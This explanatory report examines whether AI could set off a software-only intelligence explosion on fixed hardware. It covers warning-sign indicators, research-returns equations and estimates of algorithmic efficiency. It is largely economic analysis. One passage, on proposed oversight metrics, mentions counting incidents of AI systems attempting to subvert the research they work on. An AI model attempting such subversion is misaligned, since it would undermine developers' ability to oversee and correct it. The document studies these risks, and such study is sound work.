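# Early warning signs of a software-only intelligence explosion under fixed hardware

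## What is a software-only intelligence explosion, and what would count as a warning sign?

A software-only intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of accelerating AI progress in which AI systems improve the algorithms, data and research methods used to build their successors, while the stock of computer chips stays the same. Researchers disagree about whether it could happen, and much of the disagreement is about quantities that only a few companies can measure.

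The computer scientist I. J. Good made the classic argument for this idea in 1966. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build an even better one. He thought this would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that machines could design better machines without causing an intelligence explosion if each improvement were harder to find than the last, or if the work ran short of something other than intelligence.

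Writers use different terms for this process and define them inconsistently. Many call it recursive self-improvement, but METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that some writers use that term for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or for research that needs no people. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress even if human labour, chips and other outside inputs do not grow. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, which is a property of equations and hard to watch for. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the term in a looser and more practical sense, for a dramatic AI-driven speed-up that compresses years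 of advances into months or less.

Automating research is different from accelerating it. A company could hand all its research to AI systems and still see progress slow down if good ideas became harder to find faster than the systems improved. Most of the signs observable today are signs of automation.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Today's frontier language models start as neural networks, large webs of adjustable numbers, which developers train to predict text word by word. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes how fine-tuning then turns the text predictor into something like a helpful assistant, and how "scaffolding", the ordinary software around the model, lets it use a web browser or work through a long task as an agent.

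Much of the labour goes into finding out what belongs in the recipe. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, look for bugs, and merge the ideas that worked into a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the rest. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work into engineering, which covers code, infrastructure and overseeing the training, and research, which covers choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next.

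An AI company uses computing power, or "compute", in three ways. Training compute is used for the run that produces the model. Experiment compute is used to test ideas before that run. Inference compute is used to run the trained model for customers and for the company's own researchers, who now use models to write code and carry out experiments.

Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final training runs took 9.6% of research and development (R&D) compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. For Z.ai and MiniMax, both Chinese companies, they compared the estimated cost of training released models with the spending each company disclosed when it went public. The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier estimate. The sample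 is small, and spending probably overstates the amount of computation used in experiments, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Still, the size of a company's latest training run seems a poor guide to how much effort it puts into finding better algorithms.

### Better software and more chips

Developers can improve a model by giving it more compute or by using the compute better. Forethought notes that GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, and that the extra scale took it from producing babble to writing working computer code. Software progress covers nearly all other improvements, including changes to the network structure, training method, choice of data, and scaffolding.

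The usual measure of software progress is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less compute for the same result. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues give, the training compute needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so a company that trains with four times the compute on algorithms 2.5 times as efficient has ten times the effective compute. Someone who sees only the finished model cannot easily tell whether an improvement came from more compute or better algorithms.

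Efficiency also doesn't capture every software improvement. OpenAI made ChatGPT by training GPT-3.5 to hold an informative conversation and giving it a simple interface. People found the result far more useful, but it is hard to say how much more computing would have produced the same gain.

### The feedback loop

Until recently people did all the research behind software progress. A feedback loop forms once AI systems do a substantial part of it:

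1. A company develops a better AI system.
2. The company puts the system to work on AI research, which adds to its research labour.
3. The larger workforce finds software improvements faster.
4. Those improvements go into the next system, which is better at research than the last, and the cycle starts again.

The second step could add a lot of labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though they allow for a tenfold error either way. The calculation assumes AI systems that are as good as experts and need no more compute to run than today's models. It also assumes that all the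 inference compute goes to research, leaving none for customers. But even a hundredth of the estimate would be 200,000 researchers, and frontier companies employ thousands.

More labour need not mean proportionally more progress. The extra researchers may duplicate each other's work, or wait for chips on which to run their experiments. In the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, the strengths of the links around the loop multiply, so one feeble link weakens the whole. (Under full automation and with no such shortages, the outcome depends on whether r, the returns to research effort, is above 1.)

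A feedback loop that improves software could run much faster than one that needs new hardware. A better chip design helps only after a manufacturer has mass-produced the chips and someone has built a data centre to hold them, which takes years. A company can run a better algorithm on the chips it already has, and the improved system can start on the next improvement almost at once. Software's advantage is somewhat smaller than this suggests, because some gains arrive only with a new training run, and the longest runs take three months or more. Gains from training an existing model further, or from running it more efficiently, avoid most of that wait.

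### Fixed hardware as a thought experiment

In practice, AI hardware is growing. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *Data Insights* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Compute spending is rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Forethought holds hardware constant to see what software could do without hardware growth, but acknowledges that hardware will probably keep growing, which would make an intelligence explosion more likely than the thought experiment implies.

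Holding hardware fixed is a reasonable way to isolate a mechanism, but it makes a software-only explosion harder to observe. If progress speeds up in a year when companies also installed far more chips, an observer has to estimate what would have happened without them. According to Globaia's summary, METR's 2026 review estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, but a faster pace alone does not establish the cause.

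A company with a fixed number of chips can also change how it divides them. If it moves a third of its chips from serving customers to running experiments, research speeds up without new chips or better AI. This speedup cannot compound, because the company runs out of chips to move, but for a few quarters it could look a lot like one that does.

### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

Economists sort indicators by timing, and their labels are useful here. A leading indicator moves before an event, a coincident indicator moves with it, and a lagging indicator moves after it. The label depends on the event. For example, a rising share of AI-written code is a lagging indicator of the automation of coding, but it may be a leading indicator of faster software progress, which depends on much besides code.

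Two groups published catalogues of possible warning signs in early 2026. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. It sorts indicators into broad abilities (such as completing long or messy tasks), benchmarks (standard tests) of skill at AI research, and evidence from inside companies. Benchmarks can give advance warning because a system must be capable of a task before anyone can rely on it. Evidence from companies reflects real use but lags behind it.

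The CSET report arranges research skills as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, then conducting experiments, then coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership at the top. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the upper two rungs, so evidence about the skills that matter most for full automation might appear only shortly before it happens. They suggest measuring how long AI takes to move between the lower rungs, which may give some idea of when it will reach the highest. They rate three indicators as both especially valuable and especially feasible to collect now: the length of tasks that AI can complete, measurements of the pace of AI research, and the impressions of researchers inside the companies.

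In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Charles Foster of METR calls one benchmark "an early warning sign" because there is "a big gap" between it and what automating AI research would take. That gap also makes such benchmarks an imprecise guide to how much time is left.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics and assesses each for feasibility and sensitivity. Four concern only oversight, meaning whether people still understand and control the research. One of these counts incidents of attempted subversion by AI systems. The other ten bear on how far automation has gone, and five of those also bear on the pace of progress. The ten include test scores, staff surveys, software that tracks how researchers spend their time, and lists of what AI systems may do without human approval. Chan, Padarath and colleagues concede that many of the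 metrics are lagging, and that there may be considerably less time left to respond once the trends look worrying.

The table arranges the main signs by their place in the feedback loop. Each timing is a rough judgement of when the sign would appear relative to a speed-up in software progress.

| Link in the loop | Observable sign | Timing | Who can see it | One way it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
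| AI skill at research | Scores on AI research tasks; length of task completed | Leading | Anyone, for public models; companies earlier, for internal ones | Test tasks are tidier than real research |
| Use inside companies | Share of code that AI writes; size of tasks that staff delegate | Leading | Companies; outsiders when companies publish | Volume of code says little about its value |
| Labour: output | Speed-up that researchers report | Leading or coincident | Companies, through surveys | People misjudge their own productivity |
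| Labour: hiring | Number and seniority of researchers | Lagging | Companies; outsiders in part, from LinkedIn | People may become more valuable until the last tasks fall to AI, so hiring can rise |
| Compute inputs | Share of compute that runs AI for internal work | Leading or coincident | Companies; outsiders roughly, from spending | Customer demand also changes the split |
| Experiment throughput | Experiments per researcher | Coincident | Companies | More chips also allow more experiments |
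| Algorithmic gains | Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Coincident | Companies; outsiders later, from public models | Some gains appear only at larger scale, so growth in compute can pass for better software |
| Overall progress | Slope of broad capability measures | Lagging | Anyone, for public models | More chips or a new training method can bend the curve |

Several of these pitfalls have already appeared in practice. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. At OpenAI, experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, in data going back to January 2025, but the company says its available compute had also grown significantly.

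Overall progress has also sped up for reasons that don't require a feedback loop. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. This was roughly when developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In a related analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers had pushed for improvement. A fourth measure showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

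According to the table, outsiders can see the two ends of the loop, skill on tests and overall progress, fairly well, but they have a poor view of everything in between. Toner and colleagues say companies release patchy data about the middle because it takes effort to collect, some of it is commercially sensitive, and a company may prefer to publish the figures that attract investors. Chan and colleagues also worry that a company could understate how much it has automated if it fears government intervention. Even at the two ends, what outsiders can see depends on companies releasing their models. If a company kept its best system for its own research, outside testers would be measuring an older one.

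## When would AI research speed itself up without more chips?

Most analyses of a software-only intelligence explosion start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research effort turns into better technology. Chan and colleagues write it this way for AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research labour, human or artificial, and dA/dt is the speed at which software quality rises. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work, so economists normally expect λ to be below 1. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a team of constant size would improve software by the same percentage every year. When β is above 0,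 that percentage shrinks as software improves, because the team has already found the easy improvements.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of software:

growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

Suppose a company doubles its research labour once and then holds it constant. Progress speeds up by a factor of 2^λ. But each later doubling of software quality slows progress by a factor of 2^β, so after λ/β doublings the company is back at its old pace. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, one doubling of effort yields r doublings of software quality.

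When people do the research, labour grows only if companies hire. Under full automation it grows whenever the software improves, and Chan and colleagues assume that the two grow in proportion, so E = kA for some constant k. This is natural if better software makes AI researchers cheaper to run, because halving the compute each one needs lets the same chips run twice as many. It is less obvious if better software makes them smarter, and Chan and colleagues call the assumption "potentially questionable" in that case. Putting kA in place of E gives

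growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is another constant. The growth rate now rises with software quality only if λ is larger than β, which is the same as r being above 1. One doubling of labour buys r doublings of software, and these bring back r doublings of labour. If r is above 1, each trip around the loop returns more than it used up.

### A worked example

Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three subfields of AI research. That makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast software improvements alone double the efficiency of training. The next takes about 3.4 months and the one after that 2.6. Progress becomes ten times as fast after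 about 8.5 doublings, and nine doublings take about 17 months. AI companies would then make as much progress in about five weeks as they make in a year at today's pace.

The λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress. The answer also depends a good deal on λ. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, uses a λ of 0.6. With that value and the same r, progress still accelerates but takes about three years to reach a tenfold pace.

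The first row of the table is the example from Chan and colleagues. The other rows start from the same 4.5-month doubling and change the exponents.

| r | λ | β | Length of the ninth doubling | Time for nine doublings | Pace after nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 1.40 | 1.01 | 0.5 months | 17 months | 11 times the starting pace |
| 1.39 | 0.60 | 0.433 | 1.8 months | 27 months | 2.8 times the starting pace |
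| 1 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 4.5 months | 41 months | Unchanged |
| 0.8 | 1.40 | 1.75 | 31 months | 129 months | A ninth of the starting pace |

If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 27% longer than the last. Even though research is fully automated and every new system is better than its predecessor, progress is very slow after nearly eleven years.

### A jump in pace and a pace that keeps rising

All four rows leave out the jump that full automation would probably cause when it arrived. If a company could suddenly run many times more AI researchers than it has human ones, progress would speed up at once, whatever the value of r. Afterwards, the faster pace would fade if r is below 1, while the acceleration would sustain itself if r is above 1.

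A single doubling in the pace of progress doesn't show which kind of speed-up it is. The useful evidence would be several successive doublings, with labour and chips either fixed or carefully accounted for.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the main argument for a software-only explosion in a Forethought report that holds hardware constant. They distinguished a jump in the pace of AI progress from continued acceleration, and expected the jump soon after full automation. To judge whether progress would then accelerate, they compared how fast AI software had been improving with how fast the number of researchers had been growing. When both grow steadily, the first rate divided by the second is r, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. They concluded that it probably is. The two main obstacles they saw were the fixed supply of compute for experiments and the months it takes to train each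 new system. They thought both could probably be worked around, since better algorithms also let experiments and training runs use less compute.

### How fast and how far

Davidson and Houlden then simulated what might follow. They start from AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, and they hold compute constant from then on. The inputs are ranges rather than single numbers:

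| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial jump in the pace of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement before software reaches its limits, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in pace from one doubling of parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial jump is much smaller than the 900-fold increase in labour because extra researchers duplicate work and share the same chips. In one of their estimates, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress only 2.8 times, and making each of them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of about 15. Their surveys and other methods mostly gave factors between 5 and 28, and they deliberately chose a lower median.

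In each run of the simulation, r falls by a constant amount every time software doubles and reaches zero at the limit. Across many runs, the simulation gave a 57% chance of at least three years of AI progress happening within one year, and an 18% chance of at least ten. The chances of the same amounts happening within four months were 41% and 12%. A "year of progress" means a year at recent rates, from software and chips together. Davidson and Houlden assume that software supplied half of that progress, so three years of progress without more chips requires six years' worth of software gains.

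With the median inputs, progress is less explosive than the term "intelligence explosion" suggests. If r starts at 1.2 and falls steadily to zero, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limit, and progress slows from there. Even before that point, each doubling of software raises the pace by at most 3.5%, so most of the speed-up comes from the initial jump. The most dramatic outcomes also require a high r and distant limits.

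Davidson and Houlden also ran a version in which AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32% in this version, but they had also assumed a higher r and more room for improvement to reflect the earlier starting point. They call the whole exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers, which seems right because several of the inputs are guesses.

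### When people still do part of the work

No company has fully automated its research. While AI handles only some of the tasks, a doubling of software quality adds much less than a doubling of research effort. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, names three things that decide how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and how badly the remaining tasks hold up the rest. (This is Benjamin Jones, another economist.)

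Cunningham and colleagues replace the condition r > 1 with the condition that the product of three quantities exceeds 1: r, how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had each been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold, and they assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency raises it by the same amount. Acceleration then sustains itself only if each extra ECI point raises research effort by at least about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

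The actual figure appears to be lower. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Surveyed Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from a model released near the end of that period, compared with no clear gain at the start. If the gain was spread evenly, productivity rose by about 9% per index point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

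However, the recent rate could be higher than the average. If one of the two doublings in that fourfold gain had come in the last four of the 16 points, the rate over those four would have been about 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the rate has been increasing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

They also expect "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up one part of the work until the other parts become the constraint. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the compute. If AI cut the compute needed for one of them to almost nothing, overall efficiency would still only double. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can improve by a factor of two at most. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration could therefore hold during a spurt and stop holding when the spurt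 ended. AI may also improve much more at the narrow skills needed to improve algorithms than at other work, so AI research could accelerate while the wider economy changed little.

In 2026, Davidson and Houlden, with Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek, extended the analysis to several feedback loops at once. For example, more capable AI can raise revenue, which pays for more chips, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues describe the method as setting out in a grid how strongly each input speeds up the growth of every other input, then calculating the grid's dominant eigenvalue, a single number that measures the strength of the whole network. Growth accelerates if this number is above 1, so several loops can sustain acceleration together even if each is too weak to do so alone. The 2026 work also found that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could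 in principle lead to an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate. That result relies on hardware improving too, so it only indirectly supports the software-only case.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, holds chips and human labour fixed and asks what partial automation requires. He objects that the simple equation lets quantity substitute for quality without limit, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the research output that AI gets from each unit of compute on those tasks.

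An explosion needs both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but the tasks left to people limit the overall pace. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow. Each has its own version of r, and whether an explosion happens depends on the lower one. Full automation isn't necessary. In Tadepalli's model, people always keep some tasks, but each halving of their share raises the ceiling on total research output about sixfold, so the acceleration never stops if their share shrinks quickly enough.

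Tadepalli estimates the returns for capability at 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and for efficiency at 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulations. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of them, and he calculates that knowing its true growth rate would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth exploded, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. This suggests that monitoring the compute needed for a fixed task is at least as important as monitoring the new tasks AI can do. The estimates leave out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, which could make an explosion less likely.

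### Limits on working in parallel

Another weakness of the equation is that, even with λ below 1, it implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He points out that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, build and test improvements over several rounds.

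Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that some computations in an AI experiment must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments at once without making any single experiment shorter. A million AI researchers would also need a million useful tasks and a way to learn from each other's results. He calls the means of dividing up and recombining such work "parallelization technology". Tools that coordinate teams of AI agents are an example.

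If this technology improves at least as fast as research labour grows, r > 1 still determines whether there is an explosion. If it improves more slowly than labour but faster than the technology under study, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. In Trammell's model, then, r > 1 is still necessary for an explosion on fixed inputs but no longer sufficient.

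*AgentRxiv* (2025) gives a small example of poor returns from parallel research. Three automated laboratories working in parallel wrote 120 papers and reached 79.8% accuracy on their task, while a single laboratory working in sequence reached 78.2% with 40 papers. The parallel laboratories got to each level of accuracy sooner, but they sometimes duplicated each other's experiments. It is unclear how much of the poor return came from duplication and how much from a task that was running out of easy gains. Trammell proposes an experiment that could separate the two by giving increasingly large teams of AI agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

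He also notes that AI researchers may be easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with identical knowledge and share code and results without years of training. That could allow a large one-time increase in how many can usefully work together, though there would still be a limit.

### The time between rounds

In the example from Chan and colleagues, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. No one expects this to happen, so it is unclear how much of the acceleration comes from treating research as a smooth process in which every improvement immediately speeds up further research.

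In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the "generation time". If that time is fixed, only a finite number of trips fit in before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount, so capability cannot become infinite by then, however large the gains per trip. For capability to become infinite in a finite period, the generation time must shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many trips to fit into that period. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also treats delay as a central factor, along with the strength of the feedback and the rate at which improvements become harder.

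Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are short, such as an agent rewriting the software around itself in seconds, but these cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research. He finds it plausible that automation would first shorten generation times and raise the growth rate, that growth would then continue at a fast but constant rate once generation times reached their minimum, and that it would later level off.

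Training time is the obvious candidate for such a floor. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their simulation in which training runs must become shorter as progress speeds up, so some software gains go into faster training rather than better AI. The results barely changed. But they assume developers can keep shortening the runs, which Ord doubts.

The difference matters most late in an explosion. Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in finite time. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year.

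Ord's more troubling result for anyone watching for warning signs is that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. The outcome depends on what happens at capability levels no one has reached yet. For example, if growth in some measure of AI capability rose from 10% a month to 20% and then 30%, it would be faster than exponential, but this wouldn't show that the process was heading for infinity. A measured r above 1 is still evidence for an explosion, though limited. Small errors also matter a great deal when r is very close to 1, as it is in Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07.

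Whether progress looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord suggests that governments could require companies to report their generation times, particularly for initial training and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

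### Where a run would end

Acceleration must eventually stop, because a given set of chips can do only so many computations and there must be some best way of using them. As software approaches that limit, r falls below 1. Ord lists several limits that might come sooner, including those of neural networks as a method, a lack of training data in some fields, and flaws in the AI systems that started the process. An explosion could therefore end while AI is still far less capable than physics allows.

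Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate how much more efficient AI training could become by comparing AI with the human brain. A person's lifetime of learning takes very roughly 10^24 computations, and they suppose that training the first AI able to automate research would take 10^28. Matching human learning would then reduce the computation by a factor of 10,000, give or take a factor of 100. They add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for ways AI could learn more efficiently than people do, such as studying only relevant, very high-quality material. They acknowledge that the total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude is largely guesswork, and it far exceeds any recorded gain in training efficiency.

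The tenfold speed-up in Chan and colleagues' example needs much less room for software to improve. Its nine doublings amount to a 512-fold improvement in software, somewhat less than the 700-fold gain since 2019 in the efficiency of training a model to match GPT-2, though the two figures measure efficiency differently. If r stayed near 1.39, there would be enough room even under the lowest estimate of the distance to the limits. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, however, r starts falling with the first doubling.

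## What does past progress say about returns to research effort?

In most fields that economists have examined, each further improvement takes more research than the last. Yet AI software has been improving several-fold a year. Both can be true because the number of people working on AI has also grown very fast, and r depends on how fast the software improves relative to that growth.

### Where the method comes from

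In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the pace of improvement in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development with the research that went into it. They found that keeping up the same pace took more and more research. By the 2010s, doubling the density of computer chips at the same rate took more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s.

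Hardware had an r far above 1 over those four decades, even though ideas got much harder to find. Chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled only a little more than four times, so each doubling of effort went with nearly five doublings of density. Chan and colleagues caution that Bloom and his co-authors measured research in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people. A software-only explosion would add only labour, and the r for labour alone is lower.

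To apply the method to AI, researchers usually take algorithmic efficiency as the output and some count of researchers as the input. Suppose the compute needed for a given result halves three times while the number of researchers doubles twice. If both trends are steady, r is 1.5. This calculation attributes all efficiency gains to the counted researchers, including gains from people outside the count and from having more chips.

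### Ho and Whitfill's estimates

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). Ho and Whitfill looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They used existing estimates of efficiency as the output and the number of published papers in each field as the input, as a stand-in for the number of researchers.

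Chan and colleagues' central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for computer vision is 1.26, with a 90% range of 0.73 to 2.09. For language models it is 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. Reinforcement learning has the widest range, from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Tadepalli also lists an earlier estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

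Ho and Whitfill then estimated r with a second measure of research input, based on OpenAI's growth since it released ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI's staff had grown about 2.3-fold a year and its compute spending about 3.7-fold, while training efficiency across the field had roughly tripled each year. Counting only staff would make r about 1.3. Ho and Whitfill counted both staff and compute, giving compute two-thirds of the weight because it accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, and got an r of just under 1.

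Under the second version, if compute makes up two-thirds of research effort and stops growing because hardware is fixed, extra labour achieves only a third as much, and all the estimates fall below 1. This assumes that labour can substitute moderately well for compute, which is disputed.

Ho and Whitfill consider their own data poor. A count of language-model papers misses ideas that came from elsewhere, such as residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a network and came largely from computer vision. Company figures also miss academic research. If academic research has grown more slowly than the companies have, a fuller count would show slower growth in effort and therefore a higher r. The output data are no better, because they give only an average rate over many years, and Ho and Whitfill had to assume that progress was steady throughout.

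The choice of whom to count can affect estimates of r more than anything else. Tadepalli's r of 1.07 for efficiency assumes that research effort grew as fast as headcount at the leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold a year. But he notes that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew only about 23% a year. Using that figure instead would raise r above 4.

The equation may also fail during an intelligence explosion, which would multiply research labour many times over within a few years. Economists built the equation for economies in which productivity and the number of researchers grow by a few percent a year.

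Ho and Whitfill propose three experiments. The first would separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms, which statistical studies of published models can't do because nobody controlled what went into each model. The second would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how much each group discovers. The third would test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, a shortage of chips would matter less. Few organisations could run this third experiment, because checking a method at frontier scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run.

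### How fast have algorithms improved?

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, made an influential early estimate of algorithmic progress. They retrained well-known image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. Efficiency had doubled every 16 months, faster than hardware improved.

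The standard historical estimate for language models is that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used 231 models from 2012 to 2023 to fit an equation that predicts a model's error from its size, the amount of data it trained on, and its date. The equation uses the date to represent algorithmic progress, treating a later model as though it were larger and had trained on more data.

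If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, the total gain would be 22,000-fold, but the study's data show no gain as large as 10,000-fold. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, and the study attributes 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to that growth.

The recent figure of about 4.5 months in Chan and colleagues' example comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025). They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models. Models in a family share a recipe and differ mainly in compute, so the comparison shows how much capability extra compute adds. They attributed any further gain among frontier models to software.

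Using 2.7 times as much compute raises capability by about 0.17 points on the paper's scale. Software added about 0.30 points a year, so it had the same effect as a sixfold increase in compute each year. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 0.17 figure. The estimated gain is four- to fivefold a year based on the two older Llama families, and 20-fold based on the newest. Across all three, the estimates range from no gain to 50-fold.

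The doubling times of 16, 8.4 and 4.5 months do not establish that progress is accelerating, because they come from different measures (image classification, text prediction and benchmark scores, respectively) and each study used a different method. Method alone can make a large difference. For image classification, Hernandez and Brown found a doubling time of 16 months, while a later study by Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found nine. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues also compared progress before and after several dates and found no strong evidence of a speed-up, although it could easily have missed a modest one.

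A newsletter essay from Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold a year once all training is included, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. It also describes a serious objection from Whitfill: the 2024 study wrongly assumed that every developer had equally good software at any given date. Correcting for this might make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

### Inventions that pay off at scale

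Developers introduced new methods while building much larger models, so statistical studies have trouble separating the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to get around this by training models and reconstructing the 22,000-fold gain from the contributions of individual improvements.

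In one study, researchers swapped individual innovations in and out of small language models. Most of the innovations reduced the compute needed by less than half. Combined, all the changes they tested made a small model only 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Even with generous allowances for better data and other untested changes, the estimated total gain was below 100-fold.

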